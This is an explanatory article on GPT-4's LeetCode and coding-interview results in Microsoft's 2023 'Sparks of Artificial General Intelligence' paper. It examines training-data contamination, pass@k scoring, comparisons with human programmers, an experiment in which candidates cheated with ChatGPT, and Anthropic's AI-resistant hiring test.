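# GPT-4's LeetCode interview and coding results in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023)

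## March 2023: what the Microsoft researchers tested

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, which lets it answer questions and write prose and computer code. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. Later that month, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They argued that an early version of GPT-4 was already an incomplete form of artificial general intelligence, meaning software that can take on any intellectual task. Part of their evidence came from LeetCode, a website of short programming problems that people use to prepare for job interviews. GPT-4 passed the site's mock hiring tests for large technology companies. The researchers also chose a separate set of 100 problems newer than its training data, and it solved roughly 38 of them at the first attempt.

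Newer models score much higher. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 99 LeetCode problems, a third of them hard, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 99.7%. The 2023 results are still of interest mainly because of how people interpreted them. By the end of March 2023, the press had presented the results of a practice test as a claim about hiring.

Microsoft had a stake in the results. Fortune (2023) described it, on the day of the release, as a backer of OpenAI. BigDATAwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023) put the partnership at $10 billion and warned that Microsoft stood to gain from announcing an early success. Bubeck's team had six months with an unrestricted version of the model, which OpenAI had not yet fine-tuned for the public, while working to build GPT-4 into the Bing search engine. Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers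 say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance* noted that outsiders could not rerun the tests on the same model and that Microsoft said the public version was less powerful. Microsoft's interest is less of a concern for the LeetCode results than for much of the paper, because a website marked the answers. Other researchers later ran a similar test on the public version and got similar scores.

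### How LeetCode marks a program

LeetCode rates its problems easy, medium or hard. Arefin, Heya and colleagues write in *Unmasking the Giant* that companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft take most of their interview questions directly from the site. In *Comparing large language models and human programmers for generating programming code*, Hou and Ji (2024) describe a typical problem as consisting of a task description, a few example inputs with their expected outputs, limits on input size, and a few lines of starter code. The user writes the rest and submits it. LeetCode then runs the program on a larger set of test inputs, most of which the user has not seen, and accepts it only if every output is correct. A program that fails gets an error message and no partial credit.

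One of the site's trivial problems, by the account of Rua and colleagues, is to decide whether a given word is a palindrome, that is, whether it reads the same backwards. Suppose the examples show that "level" should give true and "house" should give false. In the programming language Python, a full solution takes two lines:

```
def is_palindrome(word):
    return word == word[::-1]
```

The expression on the right reverses the word, and the program compares the result with the original. A program that compared only the first and last letters would also get both examples right, since "level" begins and ends with the same letter and "house" does not. But it would fail a hidden test that used "going", and LeetCode would reject the whole program.

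Harder problems add a constraint on speed. *Think Outside the Code* (2023), a paper on improving the programs language models write, works through one: given a whole number *n*, find two positive whole numbers that add up to *n* and have the smallest possible least common multiple. Trying every pair gives the right answer but exceeds the time limit when *n* is large. Splitting *n* as evenly as possible is fast but incorrect. For *n* = 9 it gives 4 and 5, whose least common multiple is 20, while 3 and 6 have a least common multiple of only 6. The solution is to make one of the numbers the largest factor of *n* below *n* itself, which takes only a short program. Much of the difficulty in problems of this kind is finding the idea, since the problem statement already specifies the input, the required output, and how large the input can get.

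### The mock interviews

A LeetCode mock interview is a timed set of coding problems that imitates a particular company's hiring test, which the site scores. On Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), Bubeck said that his team had used GPT-4 to take mock interviews for software-engineering jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta, and that it passed all of them "very easily". On the Amazon test, it answered every question correctly and scored better than 100% of LeetCode's human users.

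That last figure is a rank among people practising on a website, who are a different group from the people Amazon hires. Neither a pass nor a rank can be converted into an accuracy rate. A candidate who answers every question in one sitting may be able to solve nearly all problems of that kind, or may have been given questions that suited them.

BigDATAwire reported that GPT-4 had passed several mock technical interviews and could in theory get a job as an entry-level software developer. On the podcast, Bubeck had anticipated a headline saying that Amazon could hire GPT-4 as an engineer, and called this way of viewing the result "a little bit misleading" because the tests' designers had humans in mind and took a good deal about them for granted. For example, an interviewer does not check whether a candidate will remember tomorrow what they did today, because people do. The paper listed long-term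 memory among the things GPT-4 still needed.

This objection is stronger than its mild wording suggests. Interview problems are useful to employers because people who solve them well also tend to have other abilities that employers care about but have no time to test. Those abilities don't necessarily occur together in a language model, so a score can be much less informative about a model than about a person, even when both scores are legitimate.

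Bubeck was less guarded elsewhere in the conversation, calling GPT-4 "absolutely superhuman at coding". His team's other LeetCode test does not support that claim, although the mock interviews alone might seem to.

### One hundred newer problems

Bubeck also said on the podcast that he distrusted standard tests because his team did not know exactly what data OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, and that data might have included the test questions. He gave the example of BIG-bench, a collection of tests from Google. Its makers had hidden a code in the files so that anyone could tell whether a model had been trained on them, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. The same doubt applies to the mock interviews, since their problems may have been online, with solutions, well before OpenAI trained the model.

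For the second test, the researchers collected 100 problems that LeetCode had posted after 8 October 2022. They said this date was after GPT-4's training cutoff, the point beyond which a model's training data contains little or nothing. They measured one-attempt accuracy, the share of problems that a single generated program solves, and five-attempt accuracy, the share that at least one of five generated programs solves.

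Researchers write these measures as pass@1 and pass@5. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the general formula that most later work uses. The model writes *n* programs for a problem, *c* of them pass all the tests, and the estimate for *k* attempts at that problem is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* programs, drawn at random from the *n*, all fail. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one works. The score for a whole test is the average of these estimates over all its problems. Suppose a model writes ten programs for a problem and two pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 8/10, or 0.2. There are 252 ways to choose five programs from the ten and 56 ways to choose five from the eight failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. If the model writes exactly five programs, pass@5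 for that problem is 1 if any of them works and 0 otherwise.

Chen and colleagues point out that a score for several attempts assumes someone who knows the tests picks the best program. On LeetCode, the website does this. Programmers at work often have no such judge, so the one-attempt score is a more realistic guide for them.

The Microsoft team also used HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems introduced in the same paper, with an average of 7.7 tests each. Arefin and colleagues count 264 coding problems in the team's study, made up of HumanEval's 164 and the 100 from LeetCode. HumanEval problems start very easy. One asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, and Codex, OpenAI's 2021 code-writing model, solved it 90% of the time. Another asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions, and Codex solved it 17% of the time.

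Hou and Ji report that on 100 LeetCode problems, GPT-4 solved 68.2% of the easy ones, 40% of the medium ones and 10.7% of the hard ones with one attempt. With five attempts, it solved 86.2%, 60% and 14.3%.

The problem set is small enough to work out the counts from percentages given to one decimal place. GPT-4's one-attempt scores fit 15 of 22 easy problems (68.2%), 20 of 50 medium (40.0%) and 3 of 28 hard (10.7%), or 38 of 100 overall. No other division of 100 problems into three groups produces all three percentages. *Think Outside the Code* reports results for other models on the same problems, and Codex's one-attempt scores fit the same group sizes: 6 of 22 easy (27.3%), 6 of 50 medium (12.0%) and 1 of 28 hard (3.6%), or 13 of 100 overall (13.0%).

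The five-attempt scores match whole numbers of problems slightly less well. The medium and hard scores match 30 of 50 and 4 of 28, but the closest count for the easy problems, 19 of 22, is 86.4%, while the reported score is 86.2%. The difference is most likely a rounding or copying error. If so, four more attempts per problem raised GPT-4's total from 38 solved problems to 53, and only one of the 15 extra solutions was to a hard problem.

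GPT-4 solved three of the 28 hard problems, so one more or one fewer success would have moved its score to 14.3% or 7.1%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for proportions from small samples, runs from roughly 4% to 27% for the hard problems, 28% to 54% for the medium ones, and 47% to 84% for the easy ones. The data therefore support the statement that GPT-4 failed most hard problems, but the sample is too small to show whether its success rate is closer to one in 20 or one in four.

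GPT-4's advance on earlier models is much clearer. *Think Outside the Code* reports that, on the same 100 problems, OpenAI's ChatGPT solved 50.8% of the easy ones, 13.0% of the medium ones and 0.7% of the hard ones with one attempt. GPT-4 improved modestly on the easy problems and tripled the score on the medium ones.

### OpenAI's scores and a repeat of the test

OpenAI had published its own LeetCode results in *GPT-4 Technical Report* (Achiam, Adler and colleagues, 2023) when it released the model. GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems (75.6%), 21 of 80 medium problems (26.3%) and 3 of 45 hard problems (6.7%). In total it solved 55 of 166 (33%), compared with 20 for the older GPT-3.5. Microsoft's set had a similar mix of difficulties, so GPT-4's total of 38% on that set is roughly comparable.

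The two sets of results differ most on medium problems, where Microsoft's score is almost 14 points higher. The more powerful early version that Bubeck's team had may explain the gap, but chance could too. If GPT-4's true success rate on medium problems were the same in both tests, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in ten.

Hou and Ji also tested the public June 2023 version of GPT-4 on 84 problems from LeetCode contests. In the version of their test closest to Microsoft's, they gave the model each problem up to five times without passing on any error messages. It solved 35 problems on the first attempt and 43 within five.

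| Model and problems | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early GPT-4, Microsoft's 100 problems, one attempt (Hou and Ji) | 68.2% | 40.0% | 10.7% |
| The same, five attempts | 86.2% | 60.0% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4, OpenAI's 166 problems (Achiam and colleagues) | 75.6% | 26.3% | 6.7% |
| Public GPT-4, 84 contest problems, one attempt (Hou and Ji) | 81% | 44% | 7% |
| The same, five attempts | 86% | 58% | 15% |

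The five-attempt scores are nearly identical to Microsoft's, so it seems unlikely that the unreleased model was much better at this kind of task or that the team overstated its performance. In all three sets, GPT-4 solved most of the easy problems, fewer than half of the medium ones on the first try, and about a tenth or fewer of the hard ones. For this comparison, Hou and Ji used only problems published after September 2021, which they give as GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, because older ones might have been in its training data.

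## 2023 to 2026: had GPT-4 seen the problems before?

Hou and Ji guarded against the risk of contamination, which means that a model's training data contains the test problems or their solutions. A contaminated score can be a correct count of solved problems and still overstate how well the model would do on new ones.

Most developers of leading models do not publish their training data, as *Test of Time* (2025) points out, so outsiders usually cannot search it for the problems. They can instead compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff, which was September 2021 for the public GPT-4. If GPT-4 solves problems from August 2021 far more often than similar ones from October 2021, it had probably seen the earlier ones. This test needs a site that has released similar problems steadily for years, as the programming contest site Codeforces has since 2010.

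### Codeforces problems before and after the cutoff

In March 2023 Horace He, a machine-learning engineer, tried GPT-4 on some of the easiest Codeforces problems. It solved all 10 from before 2021 and none of 10 recent ones. Luck is an implausible explanation, because if the two groups had been equally easy for GPT-4, the chance of all 10 successes being in the older group would have been 1 in 184,756.

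Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023) reported in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that GPT-4 regularly solved easy Codeforces problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. When they gave it the title of a problem, its answer included a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, though the round number was off by one. GPT-4 had no internet access, so it must have learned the link in training. This is good evidence that its training data included material about the contest, but not that it could recite the solution.

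Narayanan and Kapoor were responding to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, not the Microsoft paper. Their test did not involve LeetCode or discredit OpenAI's own Codeforces score, which they acknowledged was based on recent problems that GPT-4 had done very poorly on. Their complaint was about the report's many other exams, most of which OpenAI had taken from public sources and which nobody could easily sort by date.

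### Were the newer problems just harder?

Scores could also drop after the cutoff because contest writers made newer problems harder or less like textbook problems. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes more generally that moving from an older benchmark to a newer one also changes the tasks, so a difference in scores does not isolate the effect of memorization. Dates can mislead in the other direction too, since *Concerned with Data Contamination?* (2024) found that code-writing models sometimes do better on material from after their cutoff.

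Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, tested GPT-4 on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They took one program for each problem and recorded the share of test cases it passed. They also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub. A model is more likely to have seen a widely copied problem, but only if the copies existed when its developer gathered the training data. If contamination was helping GPT-4, the GitHub count should predict success on older problems but not on newer ones, a pattern that harder problems alone would be unlikely to produce.

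They found that, with difficulty held constant, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the count multiplied the odds of passing a test case by 1.045 for problems from before the cutoff (95% confidence interval 1.039 to 1.051) and by 1.000 for problems from after it (0.986 to 1.014). The effect before the cutoff is small, enough to move a 50% chance of passing to about 51%, so it is better evidence that contamination existed than of how much it raised the scores. The same analysis of Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing code, gave a multiplier of 1.478 for puzzles from before the cutoff. GPT-4 solved none of the 73 puzzles from after it.

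Roberts and colleagues say they cannot rule out some unmeasured factor that affected both GPT-4's exposure to problems and its success on them. The problems did change in some ways. For instance, the median input in the example tests that Codeforces prints with each problem grew from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 after it.

In *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (2023), Huang, Lin and colleagues, a team that included other Microsoft researchers, dealt with difficulty more directly. They sorted 4,957 Codeforces problems into three bands by the site's difficulty ratings, which depend on how contestants performed. In the easiest band, GPT-4's one-attempt accuracy fell from 81.4% on problems released up to September 2021 to 11.7% on later ones. It fell from 43.7% to zero in the middle band and from 11.4% to zero in the hardest.

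Each comparison stays within a rating band, so a shift towards higher-rated problems cannot explain much of the fall. The ratings are an imperfect control, though, because they are relative to the contestants of the day. If contestants improve, a problem with the same rating is harder in 2022 than it was in 2012. GPT-4's errors also show signs of gradual change. When it failed on problems from 2010, its program gave a wrong answer on the first test case 49% of the time. That share had already reached 77% for problems from 2020, before the cutoff, and was 91% for 2022. But gradual change should produce a slow decline in accuracy, and accuracy fell abruptly around September 2021.

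Huang and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with DeepSeek-Coder, a code-writing model released in 2023. On the easiest problems, DeepSeek-Coder solved 22.7% of those from January 2020 to September 2021 and 12.5% of those from the following two years. GPT-4's rate dropped from 73.2% to 11.5%. The newer problems may therefore have been somewhat harder for language models in general, but GPT-4's rate fell by about 62 percentage points, compared with about 10 for DeepSeek-Coder.

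Their most convincing comparison, in an appendix, is between the original GPT-4, with a training cutoff of September 2021, and GPT-4 Turbo, a later version with a cutoff of April 2023. Turbo did slightly worse than the original on easy problems from before September 2021, but better on problems from between the two cutoffs. Both models did poorly on problems from after April 2023. Since both attempted the same problems, difficulty cannot explain why Turbo did better in the period that only its training data covered. A general improvement in the model would not explain it well either, because that should have helped on the older problems too.

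### The date test on LeetCode

None of this gives a figure for LeetCode. Codeforces problems present the task as a story that the solver has to interpret. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) found them considerably harder than LeetCode's and noted that GPT-4's Codeforces rating put it in the bottom 5% of contestants. So a model could fail every recent Codeforces problem and still solve a fair number of new LeetCode ones.

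Arefin and colleagues ran the date test on LeetCode itself. They gave 723 problems to the public version of GPT-4 and split them at September 2021. The largest group was 422 algorithm problems, which mainly require finding an efficient procedure. GPT-4 solved 67% of the older problems in this group and 23% of the newer ones. For comparison, they recorded each problem's acceptance rate, which is the share of all LeetCode submissions for that problem that pass.

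| Algorithm problems | GPT-4, older | GPT-4, newer | Acceptance rate, older | Acceptance rate, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 96.4% | 58.3% | 58.9% | 56.0% |
| Medium | 75.2% | 30.3% | 51.2% | 44.9% |
| Hard | 45.2% | 5.1% | 43.8% | 40.2% |

The acceptance rate gives some idea of whether the problems became harder, though it is a poor measure of what a person can do. It fell by three to six points, while GPT-4's accuracy fell by 38 to 45. Some of the newer groups are small. GPT-4's 58.3% on newer easy problems is 7 of 12, and its 5.1% on newer hard ones is 3 of 59. But the pattern holds across topics. In algorithms, data structures and text manipulation, GPT-4 had the highest success rate on older problems and people had the highest on newer ones.

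Arefin and colleagues then removed the worked examples and the limits on input size from 673 problems. GPT-4 did about as well on older problems without this information as with it, which suggests that it recognized them. But GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 also solved between 10% and 19% of the newer problems in this incomplete form, which memory of those problems cannot explain. The team concluded that the models relied partly on memorization and partly on guessing what was missing.

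Other models show the same kind of drop. LiveCodeBench is a collection of contest problems labelled with their release dates, so researchers can test each model only on problems newer than its training data. Jain and colleagues used it to track scores month by month. One of DeepSeek's models solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September 2023, the month DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 successor to GPT-4, did worse on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onwards, and its stated training cutoff was that month.

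Scores on problems from AtCoder, another contest site, stayed fairly steady over the same period, so the models had probably been trained on LeetCode material in particular. The scores of GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 models did not change drastically from month to month, which makes it less likely that LeetCode's problems suddenly became harder that autumn.

### What this means for the mock interviews

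The Microsoft team did not use fresh problems for the mock interviews, and the LeetCode results suggest that the age of the problems could determine whether GPT-4 looked like a strong candidate or a weak one. In an interview with two medium algorithm problems, GPT-4 would solve both 57% of the time at the rate Arefin and colleagues measured on older problems, but only 9% of the time at the rate for newer ones.

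The passes are not good evidence that GPT-4 could handle unfamiliar interview questions, but they don't prove that it was reciting answers either. GPT-4 solved some problems that it could not have seen, and a mock interview may have included questions that it had seen but would have solved anyway. The score alone is not enough to tell which answers were recited. GPT-4 did write programs that passed the site's tests, whether or not it had seen the problems.

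### Could the 100 newer problems have been old questions?

GPT-4 is much less likely to have seen the problems in the second Microsoft test, which all appeared more than a year after the public model's training cutoff. Roberts and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged using a small amount of later data, but the gap is long enough to allow for some imprecision in the cutoff.

GPT-4 may still have seen a newly posted LeetCode problem before, because the question may be older than the posting. According to Arefin and colleagues, most LeetCode problems come directly from, or are inspired by, interview questions at large technology companies. A candidate could have described such a question on a forum years before LeetCode published it, and GPT-4 could have learned from the description. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even without an exact match, a model trained on so much text has inevitably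 seen examples close to any given test question, and can rely on shallower reasoning.

Standard checks would probably miss a reworded question. OpenAI's check, which Narayanan and Kapoor called "superficial and sloppy", took three random strings of 50 characters from each test question and searched the training data for them. Changing the names and numbers in a question can be enough to make the check miss it.

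Later work supports this criticism. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied Olmo 3, a model with public training data. They searched that data for passages that posed the same task as a test problem in different words, or supplied the idea needed to solve it. They found at least one such passage for 76% of the problems in a Codeforces test set, although they searched only 1% of the data from the first and largest stage of training. OpenAI's 50-character method would have removed 6.5% of the matches.

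They also trained models on such duplicates to measure the effect on accuracy. On a set of basic Python problems, training on reworded versions of half the problems raised accuracy by 2 points on that half and by 7 points on the other half. Training on questions of the same type therefore improved the model's score on the whole test, not only on the problems with duplicates in its training data.

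The 76% figure does not apply to Microsoft's 100 problems. Olmo 3's developers gathered their data years later, after people had had time to discuss and rewrite the Codeforces problems online. A LeetCode problem from late 2022 could have had matches in GPT-4's training data only if the question was already circulating. Some probably were, especially easy ones, since Spiesberger and colleagues found more duplicates for easier problems.

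The LeetCode date test gives a rough idea of how serious this is. If most new postings were versions of old questions, GPT-4 should have done nearly as well on them as on older problems, but it did far worse. Given the mix of difficulties in Microsoft's set, GPT-4 would have solved between 64 and 71 of the 100 problems at the rates Arefin and colleagues found for older problems on algorithms and data structures, and between 29 and 35 at their rates for newer ones. It solved about 38, which is close to the result expected if it had not seen most of them. The small excess could come from a few recycled questions, the different version of the model, or chance.

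The objection that some questions were recycled therefore weakens the claim that all 100 problems were new to GPT-4, and 38% may be somewhat too high an estimate of its accuracy on truly original problems. It does not show that GPT-4 only memorized the answers. It also matters less to the question of whether GPT-4 could pass a coding interview, because real interviewers reuse questions too.

### Date tests in 2025 and 2026

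By 2025, some researchers had stopped using LeetCode to test models' coding ability. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) excluded its problems as easier and "especially prone to training-data contamination". It instead used 584 problems from Codeforces, the International Olympiad in Informatics and the International Collegiate Programming Contest, each captured during the contest, before solutions or discussions appeared online. GPT-4o solved 9.9% of the easy problems and none of the medium or hard ones. OpenAI's later o3-mini, which works through a problem at length before answering, solved 77.5% of the easy problems and 16.9% of the medium ones.

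LeetCode remained useful for studying contamination. In *Perish or Flourish?*, Lang, Lang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to solve 721 LeetCode problems from 2021 to 2025 in four programming languages. In Java it solved 52.0% of the problems from before its cutoff but only 32.8% of later ones. Its accuracy in Scala dropped too, from 35.8% to 21.6%, but in OCaml and Haskell it stayed low and roughly flat. If harder problems explained the drop, scores should have fallen in every language. Training data contains relatively little OCaml and Haskell, and LeetCode does not provide starter code for either, so GPT-4o would have seen few ready-made solutions in them. However, about a fifth of its OCaml and Haskell programs failed to compile, which could hide the effect of a change in difficulty.

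*AlgoBench* (2026) offers another way to separate the two explanations, by comparing GPT-4o's accuracy on coding problems with its accuracy on altered versions of them. On the originals, accuracy fell from 82.4% for problems published in 2020 to 63.8% for those from 2024. The gap between originals and altered versions shrank from 38.2 points to 23.1, so accuracy on the altered versions fell only from about 44% to 41%. Greater difficulty would therefore explain three or four points of the 18.6-point drop, and familiarity with the older originals would explain most of the rest. *AlgoBench* treats the whole gap as a measure of possible memorization, which seems too strong. GPT-4o's training cutoff was in 2023, so much of the 23-point gap on 2024 problems is probably due to the altered versions being harder.

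The date test has become less informative for more recent models. *InteractBench* (2026) applied a version of it to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found gradual changes with no sudden drop. But each point on its curves averages all the problems from a given year onwards, which would blur a drop confined to the last few months. The absence of a drop also does not prove that a model is uncontaminated. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) cites work in which performance did not decline after the cutoff on questions that language models had written or reworded, even though the tested models had been exposed to the material.

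LiveCodeBench's latest release stops at April 2025, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), so it contains no problems published after the newest models' training cutoffs.

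## 2023 to 2026: comparing GPT-4 with human candidates

Microsoft's "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" reported that GPT-4 did about as well as LeetCode's human users on the 100 newer problems. The human figure was the acceptance rate, which covers every program ever submitted for a problem. According to Hou and Ji, the Microsoft paper noted that many of those programs may be copies of published solutions.

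An acceptance rate is the share of submitted programs that are accepted, which can differ greatly from the share of people who can solve a problem. Repeated failures lower the rate, and copied solutions raise it. Suppose ten people try a problem. Four solve it, each after three failed submissions, and the other six give up after four failures each. LeetCode has accepted four of 40 programs, so the acceptance rate is 10%, although 40% of the people succeeded. If the six who gave up then paste in a solution they found online, the rate rises to 10 out of 46, or 22%. If another 30 users paste in the same solution without trying the problem first, it rises to 40 out of 76, or 53%, although still only four people have solved the problem themselves.

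The real rates look distorted too. Among the older algorithm problems that Arefin and colleagues studied, even the hard ones had an acceptance rate of about 44%. It is unlikely that nearly half of LeetCode's users can solve a hard problem. Some accepted programs were probably copies, and weaker programmers may avoid hard problems, leaving a stronger group submitting answers. In timed contests, where copying is riskier and everyone gets the same tasks, Hou and Ji found problems that fewer than 10% of entrants solved.

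Nobody outside LeetCode can correct for these effects, because the site doesn't publish how many submissions are retries or copies. The users are also a mix of students, hobbyists and job seekers, working with no time limit and nothing at stake. So the comparison can't show whether GPT-4 was better or worse than a typical applicant for a programming job.

### Contest rankings

LeetCode's contests offer a better baseline for human performance. Each contest lasts 90 minutes, and the site ranks entrants by the tasks they solve, then by time, with a penalty for wrong submissions. It also checks for plagiarism and disqualifies entrants it catches. Each entrant counts once, however many programs they submit.

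Hou and Ji took 100 tasks from 25 randomly chosen LeetCode contests. GPT-4 solved all 16 tasks from before its training cutoff within five attempts, and the researchers excluded them. On the other 84, GPT-4's scores when given only the problem text were close to those Microsoft reported.

For the rankings, the researchers gave GPT-4 more help. After a failure, they pasted in LeetCode's error message. They also let GPT-4 use a code interpreter, a tool for running Python programs, to test its code on the example inputs before submitting. Readers can separate the effects using the counts in the Hou and Ji preprint.

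| What GPT-4 had to work with | Solved on first attempt | Solved within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Problem text only | 35 of 84 (42%) | 43 of 84 (51%) |
| Problem text and error messages | 35 of 84 (42%) | 53 of 84 (63%) |
| Problem text, error messages and code interpreter | 47 of 84 (56%) | 61 of 84 (73%) |

When GPT-4 received error messages, it solved 18 additional problems on retries, compared with eight without them. The code interpreter improved results from the first attempt. With both error messages and the interpreter, GPT-4 solved every easy task, 31 of 36 medium ones and 9 of 27 hard ones.

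Hou and Ji then worked out where GPT-4 would have placed in 26 contests: the 21 LeetCode contests held after the cutoff and five from GeeksforGeeks, a similar practice site. It would have ranked above the 90th percentile in 18 of them and above the 85th in 21. In three LeetCode contests with more than 18,000 participants, it would have finished in the top 100.

The extra help was fair to human contestants, who can run their own code, read the error messages and resubmit as often as they like, whereas GPT-4 had to stop after five attempts. But the ranking is for GPT-4 with a code interpreter and a person carrying messages to and from the website, so it doesn't apply to the 38 problems that GPT-4 solved at the first attempt in Microsoft's test.

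It is uncertain how much lower GPT-4 would have ranked without the help, but Google's Gemini Ultra provides a rough comparison. Gemini Ultra had error messages but no code interpreter, and it solved 40 of the 84 tasks within five attempts, about as many as GPT-4 solved from the problem text alone. Hou and Ji report that most models other than GPT-4 ranked around the 60th percentile in most contests. Gemini Ultra was the best of those models and may have ranked somewhat higher, but GPT-4 without tools would probably have ranked much closer to the average entrant than it did with them.

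GPT-4's speed also inflated its ranking. The researchers counted each attempt as one minute and added LeetCode's five-minute penalty for each failure, so a task solved on attempt *k* took *k* + 5(*k* − 1) minutes. If GPT-4 solved two tasks on the first attempt and another on the third, its total time was 1 + 1 + 13 = 15 minutes. A person who solved the same three tasks in half an hour without a mistake would rank below it. In the GeeksforGeeks contests, which don't reward speed, Hou and Ji gave each model the rank of the best-placed person with the same score. Speed is a real advantage of language models, but an interviewer who allows 45 minutes for a question may not care whether the answer took two minutes or 20.

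Hou and Ji think many entrants in these contests are students or professionals with moderate programming skills, but could not get details about them. More than 40% failed the easiest task. Beating 90% of such a group is impressive for a program, but it is not the same as beating 90% of the people a large technology company invites to interview, most of whom have already passed a review of their experience.

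GPT-4 also did well on tests more directly linked to hiring, the certifications that HackerRank, another coding site, offers for particular jobs and skills. With the same tools and up to five attempts, it passed all three job tests that Hou and Ji counted, for software engineer, software engineering intern and front-end developer (someone who builds the parts of a website that users see). It also passed 12 of 14 skill tests. HackerRank does not date its questions, so Hou and Ji counted only tests for which a Google search found no solution posted before September 2021. This is a weaker safeguard than a publication date, because GPT-4's training data may have included pages the search missed.

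### Candidates who secretly used ChatGPT

In all these tests, a website judged the code, whereas in a live interview a person asks the questions, listens to the candidate's reasoning and decides whether to recommend them. Mike Mroczka's *How hard is it to cheat in technical interviews with ChatGPT?* describes an experiment on whether ChatGPT could get candidates through live interviews. It took place on interviewing.io, where engineers practise with professional interviewers.

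The candidates were looking for senior jobs, had at least four years' experience, knew ChatGPT fairly well and believed they could cheat without getting caught. The organizers told them to rely on ChatGPT rather than their own skills. The interviewers didn't know this and thought the study was about how consistent their decisions were. One group of interviewers asked LeetCode questions word for word, another asked altered versions of LeetCode questions, and a third asked questions of their own. An alteration could be as small as asking candidates to sort a list of four different numbers instead of three.

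| Questions | Interviews | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim LeetCode | 11 | 73% |
| Modified LeetCode | 9 | 67% |
| Custom | 12 | 25% |
| Ordinary mock interviews on the platform | not given | 53% |

The percentages come from small groups, with eight, six and three passes respectively. Eight or more passes in 11 interviews would happen about one time in six even if the true pass rate were the platform's usual 53%, so Mroczka's claim that 73% is significantly higher is hard to defend. The difference between verbatim and custom questions is more convincing, since a gap that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time if both kinds were equally easy to pass.

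The 53% is also a loose control. It comes from people who used the platform outside the study and were not randomly assigned to work without ChatGPT, and most of their questions were in the LeetCode style. No group answered custom questions without help. Custom questions may be harder for everyone, in which case the 25% does not show that ChatGPT was bad at them or that it made the candidates worse.

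Some questions only looked custom. Mroczka gives the example of a birthday puzzle about finding two numbered cards that add up to 18, which is a well-known LeetCode problem with a story added. After discovering this flaw, the organizers removed two interviews from the custom group, and its pass rate fell slightly. The change was reasonable, but they made it after seeing the results.

The experiment tested a person using a model, and the person could improve or worsen the result. An experienced engineer can notice a bad answer, ask ChatGPT again and explain the code aloud. But one candidate gave a perfect solution and then stumbled when explaining how its running time grows with input size, because ChatGPT had gotten that part wrong. Others failed because they did not understand what ChatGPT had written. Mroczka does not say which version of ChatGPT the candidates used, so the results can't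 be attributed to GPT-4.

No interviewer reported suspecting anyone of cheating, and 72% were confident in their hiring decisions. They could hear the candidates but not see them, which made cheating easier. Even so, when a candidate passed an interview with familiar questions, the interviewers evidently had little idea how much the candidate had contributed.

### A hiring test with real applicants

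Anthropic has published a closer comparison with job candidates than any of these. Since early 2024, it has given applicants for its performance engineering team a take-home test in which they speed up a program running on a simulated computer chip. More than 1,000 people have taken it. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Tristan Hume describes how successive models caught up with the applicants.

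By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then produced a faster program than almost any applicant had within the four-hour limit. Hume changed the test to start where Opus 4 began to struggle and cut the limit to two hours. The new version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour, then stopped because it concluded, as most people did, that no further improvement was possible. When Hume told it what score was achievable, it found the missing trick and matched the best human result by the end of the two hours. In a more elaborate set-up with more computing power, it beat that result within the same time.

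Applicants and model worked on the same task under the same time limit, which provided the kind of baseline that Microsoft's 100-problem test lacked. Hume also had some evidence that scores on this task predicted job performance. For example, the highest scorer from the first batch of applicants soon found a way around a software fault that was blocking a model's launch.

This test still doesn't cleanly compare people with machines, because Anthropic allowed candidates to use AI, and the person with the best two-hour score had relied heavily on Claude 4. The time limit also mattered. As of January 2026, the best human solution with unlimited time was well ahead of anything Claude had produced, even after many hours of computing.

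Hume tried a harder problem based on his own work, and Opus 4.5 solved that too. The third version of the test uses puzzles with a tiny, very restrictive set of instructions, chosen because Claude would have seen little like them. He regretted that the test was less realistic, since the original had worked by resembling the job.

### How employers changed their interviews

When a model can pass an employer's coding test, the employer has two reasons to worry. It can no longer tell who wrote the answer, which it can fix by watching candidates work. The skill being tested has also become less useful because engineers now leave that work to a model, and watching candidates doesn't fix that.

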